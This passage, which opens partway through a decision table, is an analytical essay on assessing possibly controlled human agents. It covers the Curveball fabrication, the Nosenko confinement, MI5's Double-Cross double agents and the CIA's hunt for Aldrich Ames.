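| 36% | −8.0 | 1.0 | Limited use |
| 50% | −15.0 | −1.0 | Drop him |

Officers can agree on what to do with an agent even if they disagree about whether he is genuine. An officer who sees a 15 percent chance that the draughtsman is controlled and one who sees a 40 percent chance should both choose limited use. The five people who kept voting on whether GTPROLOGUE was genuine could not learn from those votes whether they agreed on what to do. A service that considers only full use of the draughtsman or dropping him would find the two equally good at 20 percent and would miss limited use, which is better than either.

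The thresholds depend on the stakes. If a controlled draughtsman could do 200 units of damage under full use instead of 40, full use would be best only if the probability that he is controlled were below about 2 percent. Dropping him may also do harm, because a genuine agent may try again somewhere more dangerous and a hostile one may go on working unwatched. If that harm is 2 units, limited use remains the better choice up to a probability of about 57 percent.

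### Less exposure or a better test

The service could put its effort into testing the draughtsman more rigorously or into limiting the harm he can do. In the earlier example of 100 volunteers, 48 genuine and 2 controlled volunteers delivered a damaging report. Suppose the service runs those 50 fully and the other 50 (32 genuine and 18 controlled) with limited exposure.

| | From full use | From limited use | Total |
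|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 400 | 48 | 448 |
| Better test that no controlled agent passes | 480 | 32 | 512 |
| Original test, with the loss from limited use cut from 8 to 4 | 400 | 120 | 520 |

Halving the harm from limited use is worth slightly more than a test that catches every controlled agent. That test removes two hostile agents from full use, but 32 genuine volunteers still fail it, and the service gets less from them than it could. A test that every genuine agent also passed would be worth much more, 800 in all, but no service has one.

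With different numbers, the better test could be the right choice. But a service knows fairly well what it has shown an agent, while it has to guess how often the opponent's agents pass a test. Searching al-Balawi at the gate at Khost would have protected the people waiting for him without settling whose side he was on.

### Grading sources and reports

Limited use protects readers only if they know about the doubt. Many Western services grade reports with the Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO still uses. A letter describes the source and a number describes the information:

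| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The two grades are supposed to be independent, so a reliable source can send an improbable report (A5) and an unreliable one can send a report that other sources confirm (E1). In practice, officers tend to give matching grades such as B2 or C3, which suggests they grade the report by what they think of its source.

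Readers also interpret the grades inconsistently. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) asked 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts to rate information from its grades alone. The analysts thought E1 information was more likely to be accurate than A5 information, but they called the A5 information more trustworthy. Perceived accuracy best predicted whether they would use the information. At work, analysts would also see the reports themselves, and the content might outweigh the grades.

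More seriously for this purpose, the code has no grade for hostile control. The letter largely reflects a source's record, so the shipyard engineer could still have been rated A when he passed on the false diving depth. A service that suspects control has to add a separate warning, which the CIA failed to do in 95 reports.

### Curveball

"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi who claimed his country was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. According to the National Security Archive, CBS News identified him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan, who had arrived at a German refugee centre in 1999. He was a fabricator who, the CIA later concluded, had probably wanted permanent asylum. The agency found no evidence that anyone had directed him.

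German intelligence questioned him but would not let the Americans do so. It passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The DIA's human intelligence branch didn't try to validate him. Its officers thought of themselves as a conduit and believed that a source was validated once analysts found his information credible. But analysts could judge only whether such a laboratory was technically possible and consistent with other intelligence, not whether he had worked in one.

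Several people did have doubts:

| Date | Warning | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | An American who met him thought he had a hangover, and noticed that he spoke excellent English although the Germans had said he spoke none | CIA analysts heard about the possible drinking problem and kept using his reports |
| 2001 | Satellite photographs showed a wall across the route he said the mobile laboratories took | Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them |
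| April 2002 | Another foreign service said that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of what he said | CIA analysts still judged him credible |
| Autumn 2002 | A German representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had had a breakdown and might be a fabricator | The division chief said he passed this on, but he didn't know how much depended on Curveball |
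| December 2002 | A CIA operations officer argued that nobody had properly vetted him | A memorandum about the meeting played down her doubts |

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate stating with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They relied mainly on Curveball for the claim about mobile laboratories, and described him as a defector whom they deemed "credible". The word apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought the agencies were vouching for the man.

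The estimate also attributed its claim about the laboratories to several sources: Curveball and three others, who had provided one report each. The DIA had issued a notice in May 2002 declaring one of the three a fabricator, but it had not withdrawn his report or attached the notice to it, so analysts had to remember that the notice existed. By July they were using the report again.

Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, relied on both men when he made the case against Iraq at the United Nations on 5 February 2003. A DIA official who knew about the fabrication notice attended two meetings held to check the speech, but he didn't realise that the material under discussion came from the source named in the notice.

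Officials gave a presidential commission conflicting accounts of whether the CIA's leaders were told of the doubts about Curveball, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. One officer remembered warning John McLaughlin, the deputy director, and then warning the director, George Tenet, by telephone at about midnight before the speech. McLaughlin and Tenet did not recall being warned. Even if the officer's memory is right, a warning printed on the report would have been much better than a late telephone call to an exhausted director.

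After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball's employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began there. He also claimed to have been present at a fatal accident at one of the laboratories in 1998, but travel records showed that he was abroad at the time. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, and his reports were withdrawn that May. The DIA has since begun reissuing a fabricator's reports with the fabrication notice attached.

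### Golitsyn, Angleton and Nosenko

The people who read Curveball's reports trusted him too easily. Forty years earlier, some CIA officers were so afraid of being fooled by a false source that they imprisoned one who was probably genuine.

Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in December 1961, warned that the KGB had a mole inside the CIA and would send false defectors to discredit him. James Angleton built a much larger theory on this, in which the KGB was using political, economic, scientific and intelligence deception worldwide to bring the West under communist rule. Angleton asked Golitsyn to assess other Soviet defectors and volunteers, and Golitsyn "found them all wanting", according to a CIA history of the affair. Golitsyn had an obvious interest in discrediting these rivals, because it made him more important.

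Angleton had reasons for his suspicion. Robarge (2009), in *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors*, notes that Angleton had known about the great Allied deceptions of the Second World War while serving in London. The Soviet services had been penetrating and deceiving their opponents since the 1920s, and between 1959 and 1963 Western services discovered one spy or lost operation after another. Robarge thinks Angleton was justified in presuming that the CIA had suffered too. But he had no source besides Golitsyn to guide his search, and Golitsyn's claims became steadily more fantastic.

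Yuri Nosenko, an officer of the KGB's Second Chief Directorate, first approached the CIA in Geneva in June 1962. He came back in January 1964, two months after President Kennedy's assassination, and defected soon afterwards. He said he had seen the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald and that the KGB had never used Oswald, the accused assassin, who had lived in the Soviet Union. If this claim was false, it was very convenient for Moscow. Nosenko had lied about his rank and invented a telegram recalling him to Moscow.

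The CIA confined the KGB defector Yuri Nosenko from April 1964 to October 1967, without charge or trial. It kept him alone, first in the attic of a house near Washington and then in a windowless concrete cell built for the purpose. Guards watched him constantly, and for long periods he had nothing to read. John Hart, a retired officer whom the CIA brought back to review the case, told Congress in 1978 that interrogators had questioned Nosenko on only 292 of the 1,277 days. Nosenko never confessed to being a false defector.

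The CIA's Soviet division held Nosenko and ran the interrogation. Popular accounts often say that Angleton ordered the confinement, but Robarge includes this among the claims about him that are not completely true or cannot be demonstrated. Hart named individual officers in his report to the CIA because a "unitary Agency" had not made the decisions about Nosenko.

The CIA's Office of Security reviewed the evidence again and concluded in 1968 that Nosenko was genuine. The CIA compensated him and employed him as a consultant. Hart later also concluded that Nosenko was genuine.

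### Bagley's case and the replies

Tennent Bagley, Nosenko's first case officer, never accepted this. In his 2007 book *Spy Wars*, which Robarge summarises, he argued that the KGB had sent Nosenko in 1962 to hide Soviet agents who had been inside American intelligence since at least the late 1950s. In his account, the KGB took a risk by changing the operation after Kennedy's death and sending Nosenko back with the message about Oswald. Bagley put 20 questions to Nosenko's defenders and claimed that a single "no" would discredit him. He also denied that Angleton and Golitsyn had talked him out of believing Nosenko.

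Nosenko's defenders thought the KGB would never have sacrificed as much as he had given away. The FBI had developed a list of espionage cases from his information, and he had supplied leads to KGB agents in other countries. His defenders concluded that there had to be some other explanation for the contradictions in his story.

They also questioned whether his accusers had assessed him fairly. A CIA memorandum of March 1964 called the political and military intelligence he supplied "practically nil" and counted this against him. A later critic inside the agency wrote that this was wrong, and that nobody had consulted the only three people in the CIA's clandestine service with the experience to judge such intelligence. Critics of *Spy Wars* added that Bagley relied on unnamed former KGB officers for essential information.

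The contradictions Bagley found in Nosenko's story need explaining, but his rule about a single "no" gives them too much weight. Nosenko wanted the CIA to take him, so he had reason to exaggerate his rank and the danger he was in whether or not he was genuine. His leads to KGB agents are better evidence, though how strong they are depends on whether the KGB had already lost those agents or expected to lose them soon.

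Nosenko was probably genuine, judging by the public evidence. Robarge doubts that outsiders can settle the matter, because they have only Bagley's and Hart's incompatible accounts of the events and cannot see the main case files.

The CIA could have protected itself without settling whether Nosenko was genuine or keeping him in a cell. He had left the KGB and could learn only what his hosts chose to tell him. The agency could have housed him under watch, kept American secrets from him, followed up the leads that others could check, and warned readers of its reports about the rest. The commission investigating Kennedy's death did limit its use of him, by leaving his account of Oswald out of its report.

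### What excessive suspicion cost

Nosenko lost more than three years of his life, but the damage to intelligence is harder to measure. According to a review in the Bangor Daily News, the British journalist Tom Mangold wrote in *Cold Warrior* that the CIA and FBI had established that all 22 defectors Angleton rebuffed were genuine. Robarge calls the book thoroughly researched but also the "prosecution's brief", so the figure may leave out doubtful cases. Burton Gerber also found, more cautiously, that most of the condemned sources had probably been genuine.

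Nobody knows how many other agents the CIA lost. A CIA study of the Nosenko case's impact acknowledged that its writers had not had time to examine in depth how the case affected operations against the Soviet Union. The people they interviewed disagreed about those effects.

Robarge does credit Angleton with useful caution until the early 1960s. Only one known Soviet agent penetrated the CIA during his time as counterintelligence chief, though how much of that was his doing is arguable. But he was so preoccupied with the Soviet Union that he largely ignored other hostile services, including the East Germans and the Cubans, who were both supplying the CIA with false agents during those years.

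The dispute also made it risky to take a side. Richards Heuer, then a CIA operations officer, feared that his position on Nosenko would block his promotion and considered leaving for a doctorate, according to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*. Officers who expect their opinion of an agent to hurt their careers are less likely to record it honestly, whether they trust the agent or doubt him.

### How a theory becomes impossible to refute

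Those who believed in the great deception took the value of Nosenko's information only as a sign of how large the coming deception would be. They dismissed any valuable report as feed material and took a poor one to mean that the KGB was holding something back.

This reasoning contains an arithmetical mistake. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an agent is controlled. He decides that good reports prove nothing, but that a controlled agent is twice as likely as a genuine one to send a poor report. The agent then sends ten good reports and three poor ones. The officer ignores the ten good reports and doubles the odds three times, from 1:4 to 2:1. He now puts the chance that the agent is controlled at 67 percent, and drops him.

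But if controlled agents send poor reports more often, they must send good ones less often. Suppose 20 percent of a genuine agent's reports are poor, compared with 40 percent of a controlled agent's. Then 80 percent and 60 percent are good, so each good report should multiply the odds that the agent is controlled by three quarters. If the reports are independent, the same thirteen lower the estimate to about 10 percent, which is low enough for full use in the worked decision above.

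The officer might reply that the KGB gives its agents as many good reports as genuine agents send. If so, poor reports are also equally common from both, and his estimate should stay at 20 percent whichever he receives. To learn anything from the reports, he has to decide before reading them what the KGB would refuse to release, and then clear the agent if that material arrives.

Belief in an agent can become just as hard to refute. The analysts who believed Curveball explained away the wall as an Iraqi trick. When years of United Nations searches found no mobile laboratories, the CIA interpreted this in a memorandum as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well.

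Angleton's theory put no obvious limit on who could be suspected, since anyone who had helped a suspect could be a suspect too. Clare Petty, who had served on Angleton's staff, came to believe that Angleton was either a fraud or a KGB agent.

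## Running a turned agent against his former service

Under the Double-Cross System, MI5 ran about 120 double agents during the Second World War, mostly against the Abwehr, and doubted the loyalty of many of them. It could still use them because it controlled where they lived, who sat beside them at the radio, what they sent and who read the replies.

The fullest insider's account is Masterman's *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (1972). Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the committee that cleared the agents' messages, and he wrote the book in 1945 as a secret report. He claimed that for most of the war MI5 "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". Post-war checks of German records support this claim. Every agent the Germans sent had surrendered or been captured, with one possible exception, Ter Braak, who killed himself in Cambridge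 in 1941 when his money ran out. Masterman's praise for MI5's skill needs more caution than his claim about control, because he hoped that publication would restore confidence in the secret services.

### From capture to the first message

In the autumn of 1940 about 25 German agents landed in Britain, mostly by parachute or small boat, to prepare for an invasion. They had little training. Their identity papers also gave them away, because the Abwehr had based the papers on details from one of MI5's double agents.

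MI5 could use a captured agent only under four conditions:

- It had caught him almost at once, before he could report to Germany on his own.
- Only a few trustworthy people knew of the capture, since a newspaper story or careless talk might reach the Germans.
- He believed that he could save his life by working for the British.
- MI5 understood his code well enough to send messages that would satisfy the Germans.

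Interrogators at Camp 020, a detention centre in west London, questioned each man about his life and wanted the whole story before he sent anything, because unwilling agents tended to hold something back, possibly a duress signal. But the Germans would not trust an agent who took weeks to report, so MI5 usually started sending messages once it knew the main facts. It changed small things in the first messages, such as word order, in case one of them was a signal. This could not restore a safety sign the agent had left out. MI5 could also send one message, pretend the radio had failed, and use the delay for more questioning.

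MI5 interned captives it could not use, and some were tried and faced the death penalty. A parachutist called Jacobs broke his ankle on landing in January 1941. MI5 could not use him because he was hostile and too many people had heard about his arrival, and the British executed him that August. Masterman wrote that MI5 opposed executions when it had a choice, because a live spy could still answer questions about later arrivals. But some executions helped the deception, since the Germans would hardly have believed that all their agents had landed safely.

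### The case officer and the guards

A single parachutist might need a case officer, a radio operator, two guards, an officer with a car to gather information for him, and a housekeeper.

SUMMER, a Swede who had parachuted in that September, showed MI5 how closely it had to watch such men. He tried to kill himself. Then, in January 1941, when only one guard was in the house, he half-strangled him, tied him up and rode off on a motorcycle with a canoe lashed to it, apparently hoping to reach the Continent by sea. The motorcycle broke down, but if he had got away, he could have exposed the whole system. From then on, MI5 gave each agent a single case officer who was personally responsible for his state of mind as well as his work.

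Guards could stop an agent from running away but could not make him help. The Germans asked one agent about his dead grandmother's estate, and MI5 could not have answered without him. MI5 therefore tried to win agents over. It gave volunteers a share of the money the Germans sent, found agents ordinary jobs to keep them from brooding, and tried to talk the Nazis among them out of their beliefs.

Agents also did much of what they claimed to do. If the Germans asked for a report on factories in Wolverhampton, the agent or a substitute went there and noted what a cautious spy could have seen. The agent then had fewer lies to remember if the Germans later questioned him in a neutral country.

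Radio agents transmitted under supervision. If the Germans had recorded an agent's personal rhythm on the Morse key, he had to send the messages himself until a British operator could imitate him.

### The Twenty Committee

MI5 required written approval for everything sent to the Germans. From January 1941, the Twenty Committee arranged that approval. Its name came from the Roman numeral XX, which forms a double cross. The committee had members from MI5, MI6, the armed services and the home defence authorities, and it met weekly until May 1945, 226 times in total.

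MI5 could not decide by itself what its agents should tell the Germans. If it had given them the location of an aircraft factory and bombers had destroyed it a week later, nobody would have let MI5 continue running agents. Somebody who understood the subject had to weigh the harm of releasing a fact against the agent's future usefulness. The Air Ministry might cross out three quarters of a report on an airfield, and MI5 then had to fill the gap with something harmless that still sounded like the agent.

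The committee also compared the agents' reports. Two agents who contradicted each other on an easily checked fact could both lose credibility, but if they agreed too closely, the Germans might suspect that one office was writing for both.

The Germans' questions were useful to MI5 too. In 1940 they asked about beach defences and the location of food stores. By the spring of 1941 they were asking about rations and prices, which suggested that they now expected to starve Britain by blockade instead of invading it. In August 1941 the Abwehr sent TRICYCLE, a Yugoslav working for MI5, to the United States with about three pages of questions. A third of them concerned Hawaii, especially Pearl Harbor. Masterman thought the British should have impressed the importance of these questions on the Americans, though he was writing after the Japanese attack, which made that importance much easier to see.

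### Decrypts as a check on the deception

A service that sends false reports usually has to guess whether the enemy believes them, but MI5 could often find out. Abwehr stations passed agents' reports to Berlin by radio, and British codebreakers read the Abwehr's hand ciphers from early in the war and its Enigma messages from late 1941. MI5's double agents helped the codebreakers, because the codes the Germans gave them showed how the Abwehr built its other codes.

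Masterman calls the decrypts "secret sources" and does not describe them. They showed whether a German controller had forwarded a report, whether Berlin believed it, and whether any other source in Britain was competing with it. The agent could not influence this evidence. If he had secretly warned the Germans, his controller's messages about him might have shown it.

The check could miss suspicions that German officers discussed face to face or by telephone, because British radio operators could not intercept those conversations. And a decrypt showing that Berlin believed a report did not show whether a general had acted on it.

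MI5 took a long time to accept how complete its control of German agents in Britain was. It feared, with some reason, that undiscovered agents were checking its reports. The Germans had told one recruit, HITTITE, to order late breakfasts at a London hotel until someone approached him. Masterman later thought MI5's caution had wasted opportunities, but it was reasonable because one uncontrolled observer could have exposed several agents at once.

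### SNOW, whose allegiance stayed uncertain

SNOW was Arthur Owens, a Welsh electrical engineer who travelled to Germany on business. In 1936, while he was working for MI6, the British intercepted a letter from him to a known Abwehr address. He then said that he had joined the Germans only to penetrate their service. When war broke out in September 1939, the police detained him and he agreed to transmit from his prison cell. According to HistoryNet, a warder who was an amateur radio operator watched him do it.

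In May 1940 SNOW set out on a trawler to meet his German controller at sea, accompanied by BISCUIT, an MI5 informant. Each man became convinced that the other was really working for Germany. BISCUIT had the boat turned round and SNOW put under guard. A search then found documents about MI5 that SNOW should not have had. MI5 decided that the quarrel had mostly been a misunderstanding and kept using him.

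MI5 sent SNOW to Lisbon in February 1941 with another of its agents, CELERY. SNOW returned saying that the Germans had accused him of working for the British and that he had confessed everything. Yet the Germans had taken CELERY to Hamburg, questioned him and let him go, and had given SNOW £10,000. Masterman thought SNOW had probably invented the confession because his double life had become too much for him.

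MI5 could protect itself without finding out whether SNOW had confessed to the Germans that he was under British control. It locked him up for the rest of the war and used his transmitter to tell them that he was too ill to continue. If he had confessed, the Germans had good reason to distrust TATE, another agent, because they had paid him through SNOW. They went on paying TATE, so either SNOW never confessed or they did not follow up what his confession implied about TATE.

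### TATE, captured and turned

TATE was Wulf Schmidt, a Dane who had trained with SUMMER and was his friend. After SUMMER was captured, MI5 promised to spare Schmidt's life, and SUMMER gave information that led the British to expect Schmidt's arrival. Schmidt landed in September 1940, broke down under interrogation, and was in radio contact with Hamburg from October until the city fell in May 1945.

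When he became ill, a British operator took over the transmitting, and MI5 never let him do it again. He still helped write the messages. MI5 also invented a farm job for him as an excuse for not going to see whatever the Germans asked about. His real life gradually became almost normal. He worked as a photographer, and in July 1945 MI5 discovered that he had got onto the electoral register.

TATE and SUMMER had the same training and both agreed to cooperate in exchange for their lives, but SUMMER attacked his guard. MI5 could not have reliably judged either man's loyalty when he was captured, and it relaxed its control of TATE only as he proved himself.

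### MUTT and JEFF, one free and one interned

A German seaplane brought two Norwegians, MUTT and JEFF, to Scotland in April 1941. They gave themselves up at once. MI5 came to trust MUTT and let him live in London and transmit under supervision. It thought JEFF's temperament unreliable and interned him. To explain his absence, it told the Germans that the Norwegian authorities had sent him to Iceland.

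This dealt with the danger from JEFF, but the Germans still had their own doubts. They had sent the two men mainly to carry out sabotage, and in October the Germans stopped communicating for more than a month. MI5 therefore staged a small explosion at a food store in Wealdstone, on the edge of London. Its officers had trouble waking two elderly fire guards and luring them away from the bomb, and a policeman nearly arrested the officers. The Germans' confidence returned, but MI5 closed the case in February 1944 because it feared that they had learned of JEFF's detention.

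### TREASURE, who kept back a warning signal

Lily Sergueiew, codenamed TREASURE, was a Russian-born French journalist who joined the Abwehr intending to betray it. Her controller was Emil Kliemann, an Abwehr officer in Paris (The National Archives, *World War II. Treasure's sketch of Emile Klieman*). When he sent her to Spain in 1943, she went to the British.

Her hostility to the Nazis was real, but it did not give MI5 control over her. British quarantine rules had forced her to leave her dog behind, and in February 1944 she learned that a vehicle had killed it. She told MI5 that she and Kliemann had agreed on a signal for messages sent under British control, and she threatened to use it. Using it would have shown the Germans, a few months before the Normandy landings, that the British controlled her reports.

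MI5 kept using her anyway. If Kliemann had suddenly lost confidence in her, the decrypts might have revealed it, but perhaps too late. MI5 dismissed her a week after the landings, eventually got the signal from her, and transmitted in her name for another five months.

### GARBO, a volunteer with an imaginary network

GARBO was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard who had deceived the Abwehr on his own before MI5 accepted him. He had pretended to be spying in Britain while he was in Portugal, using guidebooks and maps, and had invented subagents.

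MI5 had little reason to doubt a man who had taken these risks unasked. The greater danger was that he would contradict himself, because each imaginary agent needed a job, a home and a consistent past. MI5 kept detailed records to prevent this, and its files on GARBO filled more than 50 volumes. Later in the war, Masterman and some colleagues thought imaginary agents were generally better for deception than real ones. Imaginary agents could not escape or send a warning, though the system still depended on the real man who wrote their reports.

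### The Normandy landings

In 1944 the Allies wanted the Germans to expect their main landing near Calais, where the Channel is narrowest, rather than in Normandy. The agents reported details such as the badges on soldiers' uniforms, from which German analysts could draw the wrong conclusion themselves, rather than claiming to have seen the plans. Masterman thought German staff officers trusted such facts more than a minister's gossip. The agents reported few troops in south-west England, where there were many, and a mixture of real and imaginary units in the south-east. TATE supplied railway schedules for a fictitious American army group.

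After 6 June, GARBO told the Germans that the landings were a diversion before a larger attack elsewhere. The Germans kept 15 divisions in reserve near Calais and awarded him the Iron Cross.

Historians disagree about how much the agents changed German decisions. *Latest MI5 files released* (Wired-Gov, 2016), the announcement that accompanied the release of GARBO's files, calls his deceptions "vital". Sceptics answer that German commanders already expected an attack near Calais, and that dummy equipment and false radio traffic supported the same story. Masterman counted agents as only one of six German sources of information about Britain, and thought the Abwehr's advice probably carried very little weight. The agents most likely strengthened and prolonged a mistake the Germans were already inclined to make. This could still have mattered a great deal, because the Allies were most vulnerable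 in the first weeks.

Smaller deceptions provide clearer evidence:

| Deception | German response | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| In 1941 an agent passed on documents suggesting that British airfields were poorly defended, to draw bombers away from towns | A captured German file accepted the documents and recommended attacking airfields | How many raids this redirected |
| In 1944 agents exaggerated how many flying bombs fell in north and west London, so that the Germans would aim short | The Germans trusted the agents over radio transmitters in some bombs, which showed them falling short | How many lives the errors saved |
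| In 1945 TATE reported an invented minefield | The German navy closed 3,600 square miles of sea to its submarines | How much the actual loss of a submarine off Ireland influenced the order |

### Why the Abwehr did not find out

The Abwehr had ways to test its agents, but MI5 could interfere with most of them:

| Possible test | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Question the agent in person | Only some agents could travel, and CELERY and TRICYCLE both survived questioning |
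| Ask about his private life | This would expose an impostor but not a prisoner who cooperated |
| Compare his reports with another agent's | MI5 controlled both agents |
| Send a new agent to meet him | MI5 usually caught the newcomer |
| Photograph what he described | MI5 tried to avoid lies that a photograph could disprove, and the Allies built dummies |
| Compare his predictions with events | A wrong prediction had innocent explanations |

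The last test was probably the most promising. Several agents reported preparations for an invasion of Norway that never happened. MI5 expected this to discredit them, but it usually didn't. The Germans could assume that the British had changed their plans, or that dummy landing craft had fooled an honest agent. Either explanation was reasonable for one report, but an officer who tallied different agents' mistakes over several years might have noticed how often those mistakes helped the British.

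Few Abwehr officers had an incentive to question their agents' loyalty. Any officer could recruit and run his own agents, and his prestige, and probably his income, depended on how good they seemed. When Berlin questioned an agent, his controller defended him. Some officers also took a cut of the money meant for agents. Evidence gathered after the war supported MI5's suspicion that some had deliberately ignored their doubts, because a disloyal agent was better for them than no agent.

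MI5 once sent the Germans messages full of obvious mistakes in the name of SCRUFFY, a Belgian seaman. It hoped they would realise he was under British control and trust its other agents more. The Germans continued to believe in him, and MI5 gave up.

The Germans were much warier of people they had not picked out themselves. When MI5 placed a promising candidate where the Germans could recruit him, they almost always ignored him. This protected them against dangles but not against the capture of agents they already trusted.

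MI5's case officers also tended to overrate their own agents, as Masterman admitted. The difference was that MI5 controlled all its agents centrally, so the head of the section could overrule a case officer, and the Twenty Committee saw all the agents' reports together.

### Custody, an island and broken ciphers

Masterman warned that such good fortune would not come again. He limited his claim of control to the years between the fall of France in 1940 and the British army's return there in 1944, when a traveller from the Continent could enter Britain legally only through Sweden or Portugal. This made it fairly easy for MI5 to pick out spies. With an open land border, some agents would probably have entered undetected and contradicted the turned ones.

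MI5 was also working on its own territory in wartime, so it could hold its agents in custody, which a case officer abroad cannot do. The Germans had the same power over the SOE radio operators they captured in the Netherlands, and used it to deceive London for well over a year.

The broken ciphers were the hardest advantage to replace. Without them, MI5 would have had to judge whether the Germans trusted its agents by the questions they sent and the money they paid, about £85,000 over the war. But the Abwehr could have kept sending both even if it had discovered the deception.

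## Searching one's own service for a traitor

A service can vet its agents well, handle them carefully and still lose nearly all of them if one member of its own staff betrays them. When agents start disappearing, the service has to find out whether a mole gave them away, and the investigators may include the mole's friends or the mole himself.

### How a mole hunt proceeds

Suppose the recruiting service has four agents at the shipyard, and the home service arrests three of them, including the engineer, within six months. Somebody first has to notice that this is unusual, which is hard if a different officer runs each case and hears about only one arrest.

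Investigators then look for other causes. The engineer may have spent too freely, or his case officer may have led watchers to him. The home service may have broken a code or bugged an office. Each could explain one arrest, but investigators need to know whether together they explain all three.

If they don't, the investigators list everyone who knew about the arrested agents. It is safer to look closely at anyone who knew about at least two of the three than only at those who knew about all three, because a careless case officer may have caused one of the arrests and the mole may never have heard of that agent. A suspect who knew about the fourth agent is a little less likely to be the mole, although the home service may have left that agent free to protect its source.

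The list of suspects may still contain dozens of people, so investigators compare the dates of the losses with each person's postings, travel, meetings and bank deposits. They also look for someone in the service running the mole who has seen the mole's file. Such a source may be able to identify the mole in a day, but is hard to find and may be lying.

### The CIA's losses of 1985 and 1986

Aldrich Ames first wrote to the KGB on 16 April 1985. On 13 June he handed over documents that identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources on the Soviet Union. He had carried the documents out of CIA headquarters in plastic bags.

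The CIA noticed its losses within months, and by the end of 1985 its Soviet division knew that Edward Lee Howard, the former employee who had fled that September, could not have caused them all. *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994), a report by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, describes the search that followed in detail. By mid-1988 the CIA had concluded that the KGB had caught 16 recruited agents in 1985 and 1986. Howard had known about three and might have known about seven more, but he could not have betrayed the other six.

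The CIA had set up a four-person task force in October 1986, including two retired officers working under contract. The task force studied the lost cases for common features but drew up no formal list of suspects. The CIA Inspector General found that nobody at this stage made a comprehensive list of the officers with access to the cases, which was needed to move from studying the losses to searching for a person.

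The task force spent much of its time on other explanations. In early 1987 a Marine guard told investigators that another guard, Clayton Lonetree, had let the KGB into the American embassy in Moscow. If this was true, the KGB might have read the CIA's files there. The task force investigated this for months before most of its members decided that it explained nothing. The KGB was also spreading false explanations to protect Ames.

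In 1988 the CIA investigated an employee of the Soviet division who had known about some of the lost agents, often had trouble with polygraphs and was spending far more than his salary. The money came from his spouse's inheritance. The inquiry took a year and occupied the only investigator assigned to the losses. The inquiry was reasonable, but it shows why wealth alone is weak evidence against a suspect.

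### Ames's money

In November 1989 a CIA employee who knew Ames well reported that he was living beyond his means. The employee also knew that Ames had had access to the lost cases and that his wife's family was not rich. An investigator found that Ames had bought a house in Virginia for $540,000, with no record of a mortgage. In January 1990 the Treasury Department sent the investigator records of three large cash transactions, for $13,000, $15,000 and about $22,000.

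The investigator then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over his work. When he returned, the CIA sent him abroad to interview a source about another suspected mole, and later to Berlin to look at East German files. In August 1990 a defector described an unnamed CIA officer whom the KGB had supposedly recruited in the 1970s. Investigators spent more than a year on that lead before judging it unreliable.

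The CIA Inspector General concluded that assigning too few people to the financial inquiry probably delayed Ames's identification by at least two years. The Justice Department's inspector general later criticised the CIA for not properly referring the late-1989 information to the FBI, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Cia Blamed For Soviet Spy's Success*.

The CIA checked Ames's explanation that the money came from his wife's family in Colombia, but not very well. In July 1991 an officer in Bogotá reported, on very limited information, that the family was well known and financially stable. This seemed to support Ames, but it didn't show that the family had paid for his house.

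### The polygraphs he passed

Ames took a routine polygraph test in May 1986, a year after he began spying. He reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him. He said that his work involved trying to recruit Soviet officials and that he worried about the KGB approaching him in Rome, his next post. The examiner accepted this, repeated the questions and passed him.

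In June 1993 the FBI re-examined the 1986 charts and thought they also showed deception about disclosing secrets. But it was already investigating Ames as a spy, so its reading was not independent of what it believed.

The CIA tested Ames again in April 1991, this time because its investigators were suspicious about his money. They wanted the test to look routine so that he would not realise they suspected him. The examiners knew only vaguely about his wealth and asked the usual financial questions. A thorough background investigation had just recorded colleagues' remarks about his spending, and one colleague said he would not be surprised if Ames were a spy. The report reached the Office of Security on the day of the test, too late for the examiner to use it.

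On the first day of Ames's polygraph, his reactions suggested deception about contacts with foreigners. Four days later another examiner retested him and passed him. The first examiner wrote that he did not think Ames was a spy but was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation".

Investigators became less suspicious of Ames after he passed the polygraph, and by the autumn they had put his case on hold. The result deserved less weight than they gave it, because the examiners had not asked him to explain the evidence against him. Keeping the examiners uninformed had protected the secrecy of the inquiry but weakened the test.

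### What settled the Ames case

In April 1991 the CIA and the FBI agreed to search together. By August their joint unit had listed 198 CIA employees who had known about the lost cases and had picked 29 of them as priorities. Its members admitted that they made these choices more by judgment than by systematic method. The CIA members tended to choose colleagues who had seemed troublesome or odd, while the FBI members mostly looked at access. Ames was on everyone's list, but some investigators suspected other people more.

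The unit interviewed him that November, as it did the others, about how papers had moved around the office. He twice volunteered that he had once left his safe unlocked, with case histories inside. He was apparently offering another explanation for the losses, but this made the investigators more suspicious.

In the spring of 1992 the unit returned to his finances. Credit card companies reported charges as high as $20,000 to $30,000 a month. Bank records showed about $1 million in wire transfers and more than $500,000 in cash that his salary could not explain. In August, investigators compared the deposits with his 1985 and 1986 meetings with Sergey Chuvakhin, a Soviet diplomat whom the CIA had authorised him to assess as a possible agent. Many of the deposits came soon after a meeting.

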